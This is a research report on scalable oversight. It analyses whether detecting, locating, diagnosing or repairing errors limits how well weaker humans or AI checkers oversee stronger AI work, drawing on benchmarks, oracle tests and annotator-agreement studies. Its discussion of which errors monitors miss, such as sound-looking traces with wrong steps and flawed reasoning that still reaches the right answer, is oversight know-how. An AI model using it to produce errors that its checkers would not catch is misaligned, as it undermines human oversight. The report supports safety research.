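# Error localization as the bottleneck in oversight by weaker humans and AIs

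## Oversight as three steps: detecting, locating and repairing errors

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than whoever checks their work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the study of techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones. The overseer can be a person or another AI, and a weak overseer is one that could not reliably have done the work itself. It can often check a trace as well as the finished product. A trace is the written, step-by-step record of how the AI reached its answer or carried out its task. Error localization means finding the place where the AI's work goes wrong, and much of the research on AI overseers is about whether this is the hard part.

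Software companies already face a mild version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. After ten months, output had roughly doubled, and so had the number of proposed code changes each reviewer had to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The study shows that review was under strain, but it gives no sign that quality fell, since the rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat.

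In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which AI agents produce the research meant to show that the next AI system is safe. They argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some of these mistakes will not resemble human ones, and reviewers may struggle to identify them "even if they are in principle easy to correct". Being able to fix an error therefore does not guarantee being able to notice or find it. The methods proposed for such cases remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

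### A wrong bill for pens

Suppose a shop asks an AI for the price of 12 boxes of 8 pens, at 1.50 a pen, with a 10% discount. The AI answers 142.56 and shows its work.

| Step | What the AI wrote | Is the calculation itself right? | Figure it should have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 pens | Yes | 96 |
| 2 | 96 × 1.50 = 144 | Yes | 144 |
| 3 | 10% of 144 = 1.44 | No | 14.40 |
| 4 | 144 − 1.44 = 142.56 | Yes | 129.60 |

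Detection is judging whether the work contains an error at all. The overseer can do this here without checking a single line, since a tenth off a bill of 144 should bring it to about 130, and 142.56 is much too close to the full price. The overseer still doesn't know what went wrong, because the AI might have miscalculated the discount or made a mistake in the subtraction. An overseer with a reference answer of 129.60 would detect the error faster but learn no more about its cause.

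Localization means identifying where the error is, which here is step 3. Repair means correcting the work. The overseer, or the AI on the overseer's instruction, keeps steps 1 and 2 and rewrites everything from step 3 onward, which researchers call backtracking. In the corrected version, 10% of 144 is 14.40, and 144 minus 14.40 is 129.60.

Step 4 correctly subtracts 1.44 from 144 to get 142.56, but this total is wrong because the step uses a wrong number from earlier. An overseer who blames step 4 will keep steps 1 to 3, redo the subtraction and get 142.56 again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that backtrack over their own reasoning. When a model places its error at too late a step, the part it keeps still contains the first mistake. Smaller models did this more often. Blaming step 1 would do less harm,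 because the overseer would discard two sound steps but could still reach the right answer.

For this reason studies usually ask for the first error, the earliest step that is itself wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI checkers on physics solutions, defines it as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. An idea that the AI tries out and then drops does not count, unless the AI says something false along the way. The study did not ask which step was most responsible for the final answer, because that needs an additional and less reliable judgement. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, did look for the cause. Its annotators worked backward from the visible failure to the earliest step that introduced a new causal error, leaving out steps that only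 inherited one. In the pens example, both rules give step 3. They may differ in a run of fifty actions, because an agent's first slip may be harmless.

A trace can also contain an error and still reach the correct answer. If the AI had made a second error in step 4 that happened to produce 129.60, anyone who checked only the total would have accepted the work. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such cases among 237 solutions written by leading models. So "contains an error" has two meanings in this literature. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), which separates detection, localization and correction much as this report does, counts a solution as erroneous when its final answer is wrong, while Yeadon and colleagues count any solution with a false step.

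Diagnosis, the judgement of what kind of error has occurred, comes between locating an error and repairing it. In the pens example, the AI took one percent in step 3 where it should have taken ten, and anyone who looks hard at that step will see this at once. In other cases, diagnosis takes separate work. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns engineers who debug chip designs that accurate localization does not establish the root cause, and that a plausible diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a repair system for AIs that search documents before they answer, explicitly separates diagnosis from localization. It outputs an error type, which it uses to select the repair method, and a failure point, where the repair starts.

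In error-correcting codes, the benefit of knowing where an error is can be calculated exactly. A Reed–Solomon code, the kind used in compact discs and QR codes, adds *t* check symbols to a block of data. A receiver can then detect up to *t* corrupted symbols, and can repair up to *t* if it already knows which ones they are. If it also has to find them, it can repair only half as many. Written reasoning has no check symbols, and the benefit can't be calculated as exactly, but an overseer may similarly have enough information to detect an error and too little to locate it.

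### Which uses need which step

Much oversight doesn't require localization. If the shop only has to decide whether to send the bill, it can refuse 142.56 and ask the AI to try again without knowing that the error is in step 3. Detection is also enough when an overseer samples several answers and keeps one that passes. It can be enough even when the stakes are much higher, since a credible sign that a safety assessment rests on a mistake is a reason to hold back the AI system, wherever the mistake is. However, starting over wastes little work on a four-line sum but a great deal when an agent has worked for a day, and the new attempt may fail in the same way.

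A fresh attempt can even repair an error that nobody noticed. In Li's experiment, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems as wrong. When asked to verify and correct the 148, it reached the right answer on 43. Li suggests that the model was just solving the problems again. The study is small, but it gives reason not to treat every successful correction as evidence that the model had found its mistake.

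In training, by contrast, a developer who rewards an AI only for the final answer gives all four steps of the pen calculation the same bad mark, including the two that were fine. Rewarding individual steps requires someone to identify step 3 as the first error. It also requires a rule for scoring step 4, where the arithmetic is correct but its result is useless. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) avoided the need for such a rule by having annotators stop at the first wrong step.

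Delivering a corrected product requires detecting, locating and repairing its errors. Different people or systems can do each step. A code reviewer, for example, might notice a bug and point to the line, then leave the fix to whoever wrote it. The overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the three steps, where each rate is measured only over cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that build things such as slides, videos and simulations, concludes that improving any one step does little while the others remain weak.

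### Who does the locating

Process supervision means training or checking a model on each step of its work and not only on the final answer. The overseer locates errors by reading the trace from the start and marking each step as sound or unsound. These labels can then train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new traces in the overseer's place. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that process supervision can work better than supervising outcomes alone in mathematical reasoning. But mathematics is a favorable case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the method does well where each step has a locally verifiable answer, and that open-ended work by agents often lacks such labels.

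A critique model writes out what is wrong with a piece of work, for a human or another model to use. The critique model locates a possible error, and the overseer decides whether the objection holds. If the shopkeeper is told that step 3 takes 1% instead of 10%, there is one sum to check instead of four. In code review, for example, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes AI comments attached to particular places in the code. One developer sometimes went to that place and formed an independent view, or asked the AI follow-up questions. 89% of developers reported checking whether such comments were valid. This checking catches false alarms but not errors the AI never commented on.

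In debate, two AIs argue before a weaker judge and attack each other's claims, so each AI has a strong incentive to locate the other's errors. If one AI defends 142.56 and the other 129.60, the argument narrows until the judge only has to decide whether 10% of 144 is 1.44. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that a judge might recognize flawed work by evaluating a single point on which the rest depends. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge, with no adversary to point out the weak spot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments, human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

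### The bottleneck claim and its rivals

The bottleneck claim is that AI checkers fail at locating errors but can easily repair an error once they know where it is. It goes back to Tyen and colleagues, who found that the language models of 2023 were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning but could often correct a mistake when told its location.

This result is less clear than its many citations suggest. Tyen and colleagues divided the work into "mistake finding" and "output correction". Their main score for mistake finding gave credit only if the model named the exact step or correctly reported that there was no mistake. A model therefore scored zero whether it missed an error entirely or noticed it but placed it one step too late. Later authors have interpreted the result differently. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, take it to mean that models can repair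 an error given its location but cannot find it. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites the same work for the view that detection is the main bottleneck.

Some newer evidence does isolate localization. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that translates text into formal logic in several steps and, when the result fails a check, has a model pick the step at fault. The paper calls this "diagnosis", but it is localization. A GPT model picked the first step in 83% of rounds on one set of texts and 97% on another, regardless of where the error was. When Claude chose the step instead and GPT still did all the writing and repairing, results improved on both sets and each repair cost less.

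Theron (2026) concludes in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* that detection is what holds self-correction back. Four small open models stated their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. At the first error, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10%, the models corrected themselves more often than when it read 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. However, the low confidence was inserted exactly at the first wrong step, so it indicated where the error was as well as that there was one. Even then, the best correction rate was 38.5%. The experiment also concerns models monitoring themselves as they write, which is not quite the same as an overseer reading someone else's work.

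The other main rival to localization as the bottleneck is diagnosis. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, gave models questions about images together with a faulty chain of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% correctly. Pointing out the wrong step raised this to 84.0%, while naming the type of error raised it to 90.5%. The test used only 200 examples, with errors planted by the researchers, and Gemini could answer 81% of the questions without seeing any faulty reasoning, so there was little room for the location to help. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap with natural failures. They restarted failed computer-use agents just before the step that human annotators had blamed. The agents recovered in 13.9% of runs without a diagnosis and 31.9% with a human-written one. But that diagnosis included a suggested correction, and the prompts differed in format, so the gap does not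 measure the value of knowing the error type alone.

Repair may also be the limiting step. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when AI models noticed an error in work passed to them, they usually replaced it with another wrong answer. Sometimes there is also little correct work to keep. The pen calculation had two good steps, but *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that at most 16% of the failures of the model it studied had any correct opening part before the first error. In the rest, the trace either contained no false equation or went wrong at the first step, and repair meant attempting the whole problem again.

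## How each step is measured and how to tell which one limits the pipeline

The bottleneck is the step whose improvement would leave the most additional work correct. Researchers who call detection, localization or diagnosis the bottleneck have usually found that AI checkers score badly at it. But poor performance at one step can do little harm, because a later step makes up for it or would have failed anyway. Finding the bottleneck therefore takes some arithmetic, which the formula below illustrates with invented numbers. The formula does not come from a published study.

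### What a perfect step would be worth

Suppose an overseer goes through a batch of work once, flags whatever looks wrong, names a place in each flagged piece and has the piece revised from there. The share of correct work then changes by

*p* · *d* · [*l* · *r* + (1 − *l*) · *r*₀] − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *b*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the work that is flawed | 0.3 |
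| *d* | Recall: share of flawed work that the overseer flags | 0.8 |
| *l* | Chance of naming the right place in flawed work, once flagged | 0.4 |
| *r* | Chance of a successful repair from the right place | 0.6 |
| *r*₀ | Chance of a successful repair from a wrong place | 0.15 |
| *f* | Share of sound work that the overseer flags by mistake | 0.1 |
| *b* | Chance that revising sound work breaks it | 0.3 |

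The term before the minus sign is the share of work that starts flawed and ends up correct, and the term after it is the share that starts sound but that the overseer flags and then ruins. In the example, the first term is 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.24 + 0.09) = 0.079 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.021, so the overseer raises the share of correct work by 0.058, from 70% to just under 76%.

Next, we make one step perfect and leave the others as they are. Perfect detection means flagging all the flawed work and none of the sound work, so it changes both *d* and *f*.

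| Step made perfect | Extra gain if *d* = 0.8 | Extra gain if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) | 0.041 | 0.090 |
| Localization (*l* = 1) | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| Repair of located errors (*r* = 1) | 0.038 | 0.014 |

With the original numbers, localization is the bottleneck. In the right-hand column, the overseer notices only 30% of flawed work. Localization is as poor as before, but perfecting it would now help about a quarter as much as perfecting detection.

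The extra gain from perfect localization is *p* · *d* · (1 − *l*) · (*r* − *r*₀). If a repair succeeds just as often from the wrong place as from the right one, *r* − *r*₀ is zero and perfect localization adds nothing, however bad the overseer is at finding errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that models which backtracked to before the first error were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as models that kept the error. The example uses a factor of four. With a factor of two (*r*₀ = 0.3), perfect detection would be worth 0.046 and perfect localization 0.043, so which of the two is worth more changes within the range of that one study.

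Whether oversight helps also depends on how much of the work is flawed to begin with. The overseer in the example does net harm once less than about 10% of the work is flawed, because there is then so much sound work to break. This is a problem for overseeing very capable AIs, which may be right most of the time. The same paper measured the trade-off in models that check and revise their own answers. A single check flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers (recall) and left 66.9% of the right ones alone (specificity). Revision then fixed 6.2% of the answers that were wrong at the start and broke 10.9% of those that were right. If 30% of the answers started out wrong, accuracy would fall by almost six percentage points, though this is a rough calculation because the published rates are averages over several rounds. Requiring nine checks to agree before any revision raised specificity to 94.6% but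 cut recall to 34.7%, and the models still broke a larger share of the right answers than they fixed of the wrong ones.

The formula assumes one round of revision and gives equal weight to breaking a sound piece of work and repairing a flawed one. But an overseer of safety research may well prefer to lose some sound work to catch a dangerous mistake.

The formula also treats all errors as equally hard to find and fix. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested this on software bugs by giving AI agents the output of tools that guess where a bug is. Without any hint, an agent repaired 79.2% of the 538 bugs for which one such tool ranked a correct location first, but only 63.0% of those whose location the tool missed entirely. The same pattern appeared in all 18 combinations of tool, model and bug collection. Errors that are easy to locate are often easy to repair too. A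 repair rate measured on located errors will therefore be too high for the others, and the formula will overstate the benefit of perfect localization.

Finally, the formula goes only from detection to localization to repair, but in practice failing to find an error is also evidence that there may be no error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, some runs ended because the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step. In those runs, revision had changed 51.3% of answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. The researchers therefore made the system return to its original answer in such cases.

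### Replacing one step with the truth

An experimenter can find the bottleneck without knowing any of these rates by using the oracle test, which means replacing one step's output with the true information, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much the final result improves. *Beyond Localization* (2026) did this with three software repair systems on the same 300 bugs. Given the true locations, the systems solved 121 bugs instead of 84, 129 instead of 88, and 117 instead of 98. Poor localization had caused some of each system's failures, but each system still failed on more than half of the bugs even with the true locations.

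Such results can't be split into separate contributions from each step, because the steps interact. In the example above, perfect localization alone adds 0.065 and perfect repair of located errors alone adds 0.038, but the two together add 0.161 because each makes the other more valuable. An oracle test measures the gain from perfecting one step while the others stay at their current quality, so a small gain now may become a large one after the repair model improves.

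A useful version of the test has three conditions. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was told that its earlier solution was wrong and given no error location, a location guessed by the paper's detector, or the true location. The difference in results between the first and third conditions measures the value of perfect localization, and the second shows how much of that value a real detector delivers. The model corrected 16.9% of its mistakes without a location and 19.9% with the detector's guesses, which the paper describes as approaching the result with true locations. If so, better localization would have helped this model only a little more, and it still failed to correct about four in five of its mistakes with the detector's guesses.

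Some experiments resemble an oracle test but use location hints that may be wrong. Li gave three models hints that the models themselves had generated, then asked them to correct their solutions. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its mistakes without a hint and 15.5% with one, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell by more than half. The paper states that hints hurt all three models, but its results show DeepSeek improving from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30. Because the experiment measures the effect of following possibly wrong hints, it provides little evidence of how much correct hints would help.

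Shi, Yang and Chen also used fallible hints in their main experiment. Repair success fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points, although none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wrong hints explain only part of this, since even when the tool's first suggestion was correct, the change ranged only from −2.56 to +1.71 points. The agents could search the code themselves, and without any hint they opened a file that needed changing in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs. This means *l* in the formula was already close to 1, at least at the level of files.

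The choice of what to count as success can reverse the result. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested an agent on crashes in the Linux kernel. When the researchers told the agent which files the developers had changed, the share of crashes it resolved fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own fix rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. The agent less often merely suppressed the crash. An experimenter who counted only resolved crashes would have concluded that knowing the location makes the agent perform worse.

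### Scores for detection and localization

Most studies report scores for single steps instead of running an oracle test. Recall alone is a poor measure of detection, because an overseer can reach 100% by flagging everything. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest recall of eight models, 0.972, but it flagged nearly everything, so its specificity was only 0.078. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.525, while Fable 5 reached 0.844 with a recall of only 0.726.

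A checker can achieve a high balanced accuracy without following the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score of a simple rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer. The rule catches all 83 solutions with a wrong answer, misses all 24 that reach the right answer through a faulty argument, and flags no correct solutions. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than any of the eight models achieved without the reference answer, even though it cannot locate errors.

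*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines detection and localization in one score. The benchmark, which many later studies use, consists of 3,400 step-by-step mathematics solutions. The checker must output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. On flawed solutions, it gets credit only for the exact step. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones (twice their product divided by their sum). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a checker that approves everything scores zero. In most other fields, F1 instead combines recall with the share of alarms that are right.

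The overseer in the worked example flags 80% of flawed work and locates the error in 40% of those cases, so its accuracy on flawed work is 0.32. Its accuracy on sound work is 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.47. Another overseer with the same accuracy on sound work might flag only 40% of flawed work but locate the error in 80% of those cases, which gives the same F1. Perfect localization would add 0.065 for the first overseer and 0.011 for the second, while perfect detection would add 0.041 for the first and 0.113 for the second. Localization is therefore the bottleneck for the first overseer and detection for the second, although their F1 is the same. A low F1 on this benchmark is not evidence that localization in particular is the problem, and neither is a low score on the measure that Tyen and colleagues used in 2023.

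Exact localization is the share of flawed traces in which the checker both flags an error and locates it correctly. It has the same weakness unless the study also reports recall. Yeadon and colleagues solve this by dividing these traces into four groups. Without a reference answer, their models on average missed 38% of the flawed traces, blamed a step before the first error in 15%, the right step in 26% and a later step in 21%. The models flagged the other 62%, so *l* is about 0.26/0.62 = 0.42.

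When scoring error localization, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, also accept the step just before or after the marked one. They argue that a near miss shouldn't count as a complete failure, because a mistake often extends over two steps. In one of their examples, the annotator marked the second step of a solution to a probability problem, although the student had already overcounted the combinations in the first.

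Such a tolerance window also makes lucky hits more likely. Suppose a checker flags 80% of flawed traces, each ten steps long, and then picks a step at random. It will hit the exact step in 8% of flawed traces, but with a window of one step either way it will succeed in about 22%. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with a skill score,

(*L* − *L*chance) / (1 − *L*chance)

where *L* is the measured localization score and *L*chance is the score for flagging the same traces and choosing the step at random. The skill score is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect localization. If the checker in the example has an exact localization of 0.32, its skill score is 0.26. With the tolerance window its localization score would have to rise to 0.43 just to keep the same skill score. The physics models gained 0.111 from a window of one step, while the chance rate rose by 0.136. Their skill score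 hardly moved, from 0.199 to 0.201, so they had not been narrowly missing the right step.

This correction is probably too generous, because errors are not spread evenly over a solution. In ProcessBench, a large proportion of errors occur in the first few steps, so a checker that always blamed an early step could beat uniform chance without reading the solution. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that their models also tended to flag early steps and that a baseline with the same tendency would be stricter.

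Chance matters even more when checkers point at units of different sizes. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted one error in each of 300 medical statements and tested programs that detect false claims. One program points at whole sentences, another at clauses, and a third, built earlier by the same researchers, at "triples", each made up of two medical terms and the relation between them. A random sentence contains the error much more often than a random triple does.

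| Unit | Top choice contained the error | Random choice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| Triple | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues rank the programs by the difference, which puts clauses first. The skill score also divides this difference by the maximum possible gain over chance, and would put sentences first, with 0.41 against 0.35. The program that uses triples does badly on both measures, and its small lead over chance was not statistically significant. About 40% of the errors never appeared in any triple, so this program could not have pointed to them, but it still came second of five at detection.

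### Whether an error has one location

These scores all depend on the error having a definite location. It does in a four-line sum, but it may not when the shop lets an AI agent send out its bills and a customer gets one with the wrong price.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes down 10 boxes instead of 12 |
| 2 | It rereads the order and corrects this to 12 |
| 3 | It takes the price from last year's list |
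| 4 | A second AI, whose job is to check prices, approves the bill |
| 5 | The agent sends the bill |

The first false step is step 1, which Yeadon and colleagues would mark even though the agent corrected it at once and it had nothing to do with the wrong price. In a similar physics example they gave their annotators, step 2 contains a misread height for a fall, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The annotators had to mark step 2.

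People can still disagree about what counts as "false". Zheng and colleagues count a step as an error if it leaves out a justification that the solution needs, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is missing. A checker that correctly follows one rule could therefore lose points when scored under the other.

In long runs by AI agents, the first error is often not the one that makes the run fail. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run. The annotators blamed one error in each run for the failure. Of the remaining errors, the agents later corrected 62% themselves. Another 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

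Qi and colleagues therefore look for the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and continued correctly from there. In the shop's case, the intended answer is step 3. But the definition, taken literally, also fits step 1, since a run with no mistakes from step 1 onward would have succeeded too. A further instruction rules out step 1 by telling annotators to separate mistakes that the agent later repaired from those responsible for the failure.

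Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. They consider a run recoverable as long as some later component has the job of catching the mistake. In their example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier lets it pass two steps later, and they blame the verifier. For the wrong bill, this point is step 4. Annotators applying this rule must know who was responsible for checking what. Failure may also not be strictly inevitable, because AI agents may act differently when rerun from the same point.

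The third approach allows a failure to have more than one location. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts went through 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, giving a reason and a better action. For the wrong bill, the experts might mark steps 3 and 4, and perhaps step 5. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with the checker's ranking. The score, nDCG, gives the most credit for putting the widely blamed steps at the top. This avoids penalizing a checker for a reasonable answer that differs from the official one. But it also treats every mark as a legitimate perspective, and some marks made by only one expert may be mistakes.

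The best definition depends on what the overseer wants to do. To restart the run, the shop needs step 3, because a restart at step 4 would keep the old price. To prevent similar failures, it may gain more from improving the price check in step 4. A developer who rewards an AI for each correct step also needs to know about step 1. The choice also affects oracle tests, because the experimenter who supplies "the true location" has already picked a definition. In software, the usual choice is the place that the original developers changed. Shi, Yang and Chen found that agents also made successful repairs in other places.

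### How well experts agree

Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently judge the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93.0% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 85.9%. They agreed on the exact step in only 43.4%, or 64.3% allowing a difference of one step. The sample is small, but agreement fell steeply from detection to localization. The pilot suggests that diagnosis would be even harder to measure. Annotators also had to name the type of error, and about three quarters of their answers fell into just two categories, so the researchers dropped the question.

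Other studies have found more agreement in some settings. Two of them report Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which are 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so their figures are not directly comparable with the percentages.

| Study and material | What the judges had to name | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics solutions | First false step | 43% exact, 64% within one step |
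| *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, reasoning problems judged by three AI models | First wrong step | 51% unanimous, 74% within one step |
| Qi and colleagues, customer-service runs | Earliest decisive error | Kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding runs | Earliest decisive error | Kappa 0.67 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues, agent runs | Point where failure became inevitable | Alpha 0.64 |
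| In and colleagues, agent runs | All steps that helped cause the failure | All three experts marked 16% of the steps that anyone marked |

The high figure for customer service shows that close agreement on an error's location is possible. It may be high partly because those runs were shorter, averaging 29 steps compared with 120 for the coding runs.

Zheng and colleagues had three experts check each mathematics solution with the help of a reference solution, and added up to two more experts until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 48% of the flawed ones in the hardest group of problems, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The benchmark therefore leans toward errors that are easy to locate, and checkers may do worse on the errors that the researchers left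 out.

Disagreement among experts also limits how high a checker can score. If two physicists pick the same step 43% of the time, a model that matches the official label 40% of the time may be about as good as a third physicist. Yeadon and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 19 solutions where human annotators, AI annotators and the final label all agreed on the step. Without a reference answer, the models located the exact step 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% on the full set. Unclear labels in the full set may explain some of the difference, but the errors in these 19 solutions are probably also more obvious.

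Agreement between annotators does not guarantee that the location they mark is real. Chen, Lu and colleagues had hoped to use natural errors as well as planted ones, so they collected 40 false medical answers written by AI and asked three language models to mark the wrong passage in each. The models agreed closely, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of the marked passages accepted only one. In most of these answers, no single word or phrase was the mistake because the AI had reversed the whole conclusion. For example, one answer claimed that one part of a knee implant decides its alignment when the source pointed to the other. The researchers kept only the planted errors for scoring, so their results apply to mistakes that are easier to locate than many real ones.

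A critic can also name the right step for the wrong reason. Tang and colleagues describe one that reviewed a problem about handshakes and blamed step 2, as the human annotators had, but then "corrected" the answer to 22 when the right answer was 12. They therefore changed the ProcessBench test to give credit only if the critic's correction also leads to a valid solution. This excludes lucky guesses, but the score, which already combined detection with localization, now depends on repair too. A critic that finds the error but cannot solve the problem gets no more credit than one that finds nothing. That may not matter much for an automatic pipeline, since neither critic delivers a correct solution, but a human overseer might still benefit from the first one because it shows them where to look.

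## Judging that an error exists without finding it

A checker can have good reason to think a piece of work contains an error without following its steps. The shopkeeper did this by noticing that 142.56 was too close to the full price. AI checkers can do it by comparing the conclusion with a reference answer, solving the problem again, or looking for disagreement among several attempts. These methods test only the conclusion, so they don't show where the error is. They can also make a checker look much better at following arguments than it is.

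### Comparing the conclusion with a reference answer

Comparing an AI's answer with a known correct one takes almost no effort and, if the answer is a number, almost no skill. But someone must first work out the correct answer. This is practical for exam questions, but an overseer who already had the answer to a research problem would have little need for the AI.

The comparison is also harder when the conclusion is an analysis in prose. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a jury of language models that judged whether other models had correctly analyzed vulnerabilities in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but its accuracy was not significantly above the baseline for any of the three models it judged. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury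 accepted almost no analysis as correct.

Even a perfect comparison of final answers misses any error that doesn't change the answer. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used a program to recalculate the arithmetic shown in eleven models' solutions to engineering problems. The share of correct answers with at least one suspect calculation ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. An expert who reviewed 189 of the program's flags confirmed 171. Qwen wrote out about three times as many checkable calculations per solution as DeepSeek, so it had more chances to be flagged. However, the program checks only arithmetic. Even with an AI judge checking the remaining steps, the two together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

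Other correct answers rest on no valid argument. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe solutions that go through failed attempts and then suddenly state the right result, probably in part because the model had memorized it. They tested leading models on 32 problems for which a small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer by unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary mathematics.

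### Solving the problem again

A checker without a reference answer can solve the problem itself and flag an error whenever its answer differs from the AI's. This takes as much work as doing the task a second time. It also produces a false alarm whenever the AI is right and the checker is wrong, so the checker's specificity equals its own accuracy on the problems the AI got right. A weak overseer who could solve 40% of those problems would wrongly reject the AI's answers to the other 60%.

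In the worked example from the previous section, a checker that never repeats the AI's mistakes would flag all the flawed work. If the rates for localization, repair and damage stay the same, revision with this checker does more harm than good once its accuracy on the AI's correct answers falls below about 53%.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this method with eleven models, which judged answers from three weaker ones. With an ordinary instruction to reason before judging, a model's ability to solve a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge another model's answer to it. Averaged over the main tests, each judge's acceptance rate was also 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct. The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, this improved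 the judgments of models that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. The researchers warn that the threshold will differ elsewhere, and that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalize correct work.

A wrong answer escapes this kind of check when the checker makes the same mistake, which is most likely if the two models are related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check answers from themselves, from other models in the same family and from models in other families. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if the answering model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own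 family.

### Looking for disagreement among several attempts

An overseer who cannot solve a problem can still ask the AI to solve it repeatedly. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers per question from small open models. Sampling that many answers takes little compute for trivia questions but a lot for long agent runs.

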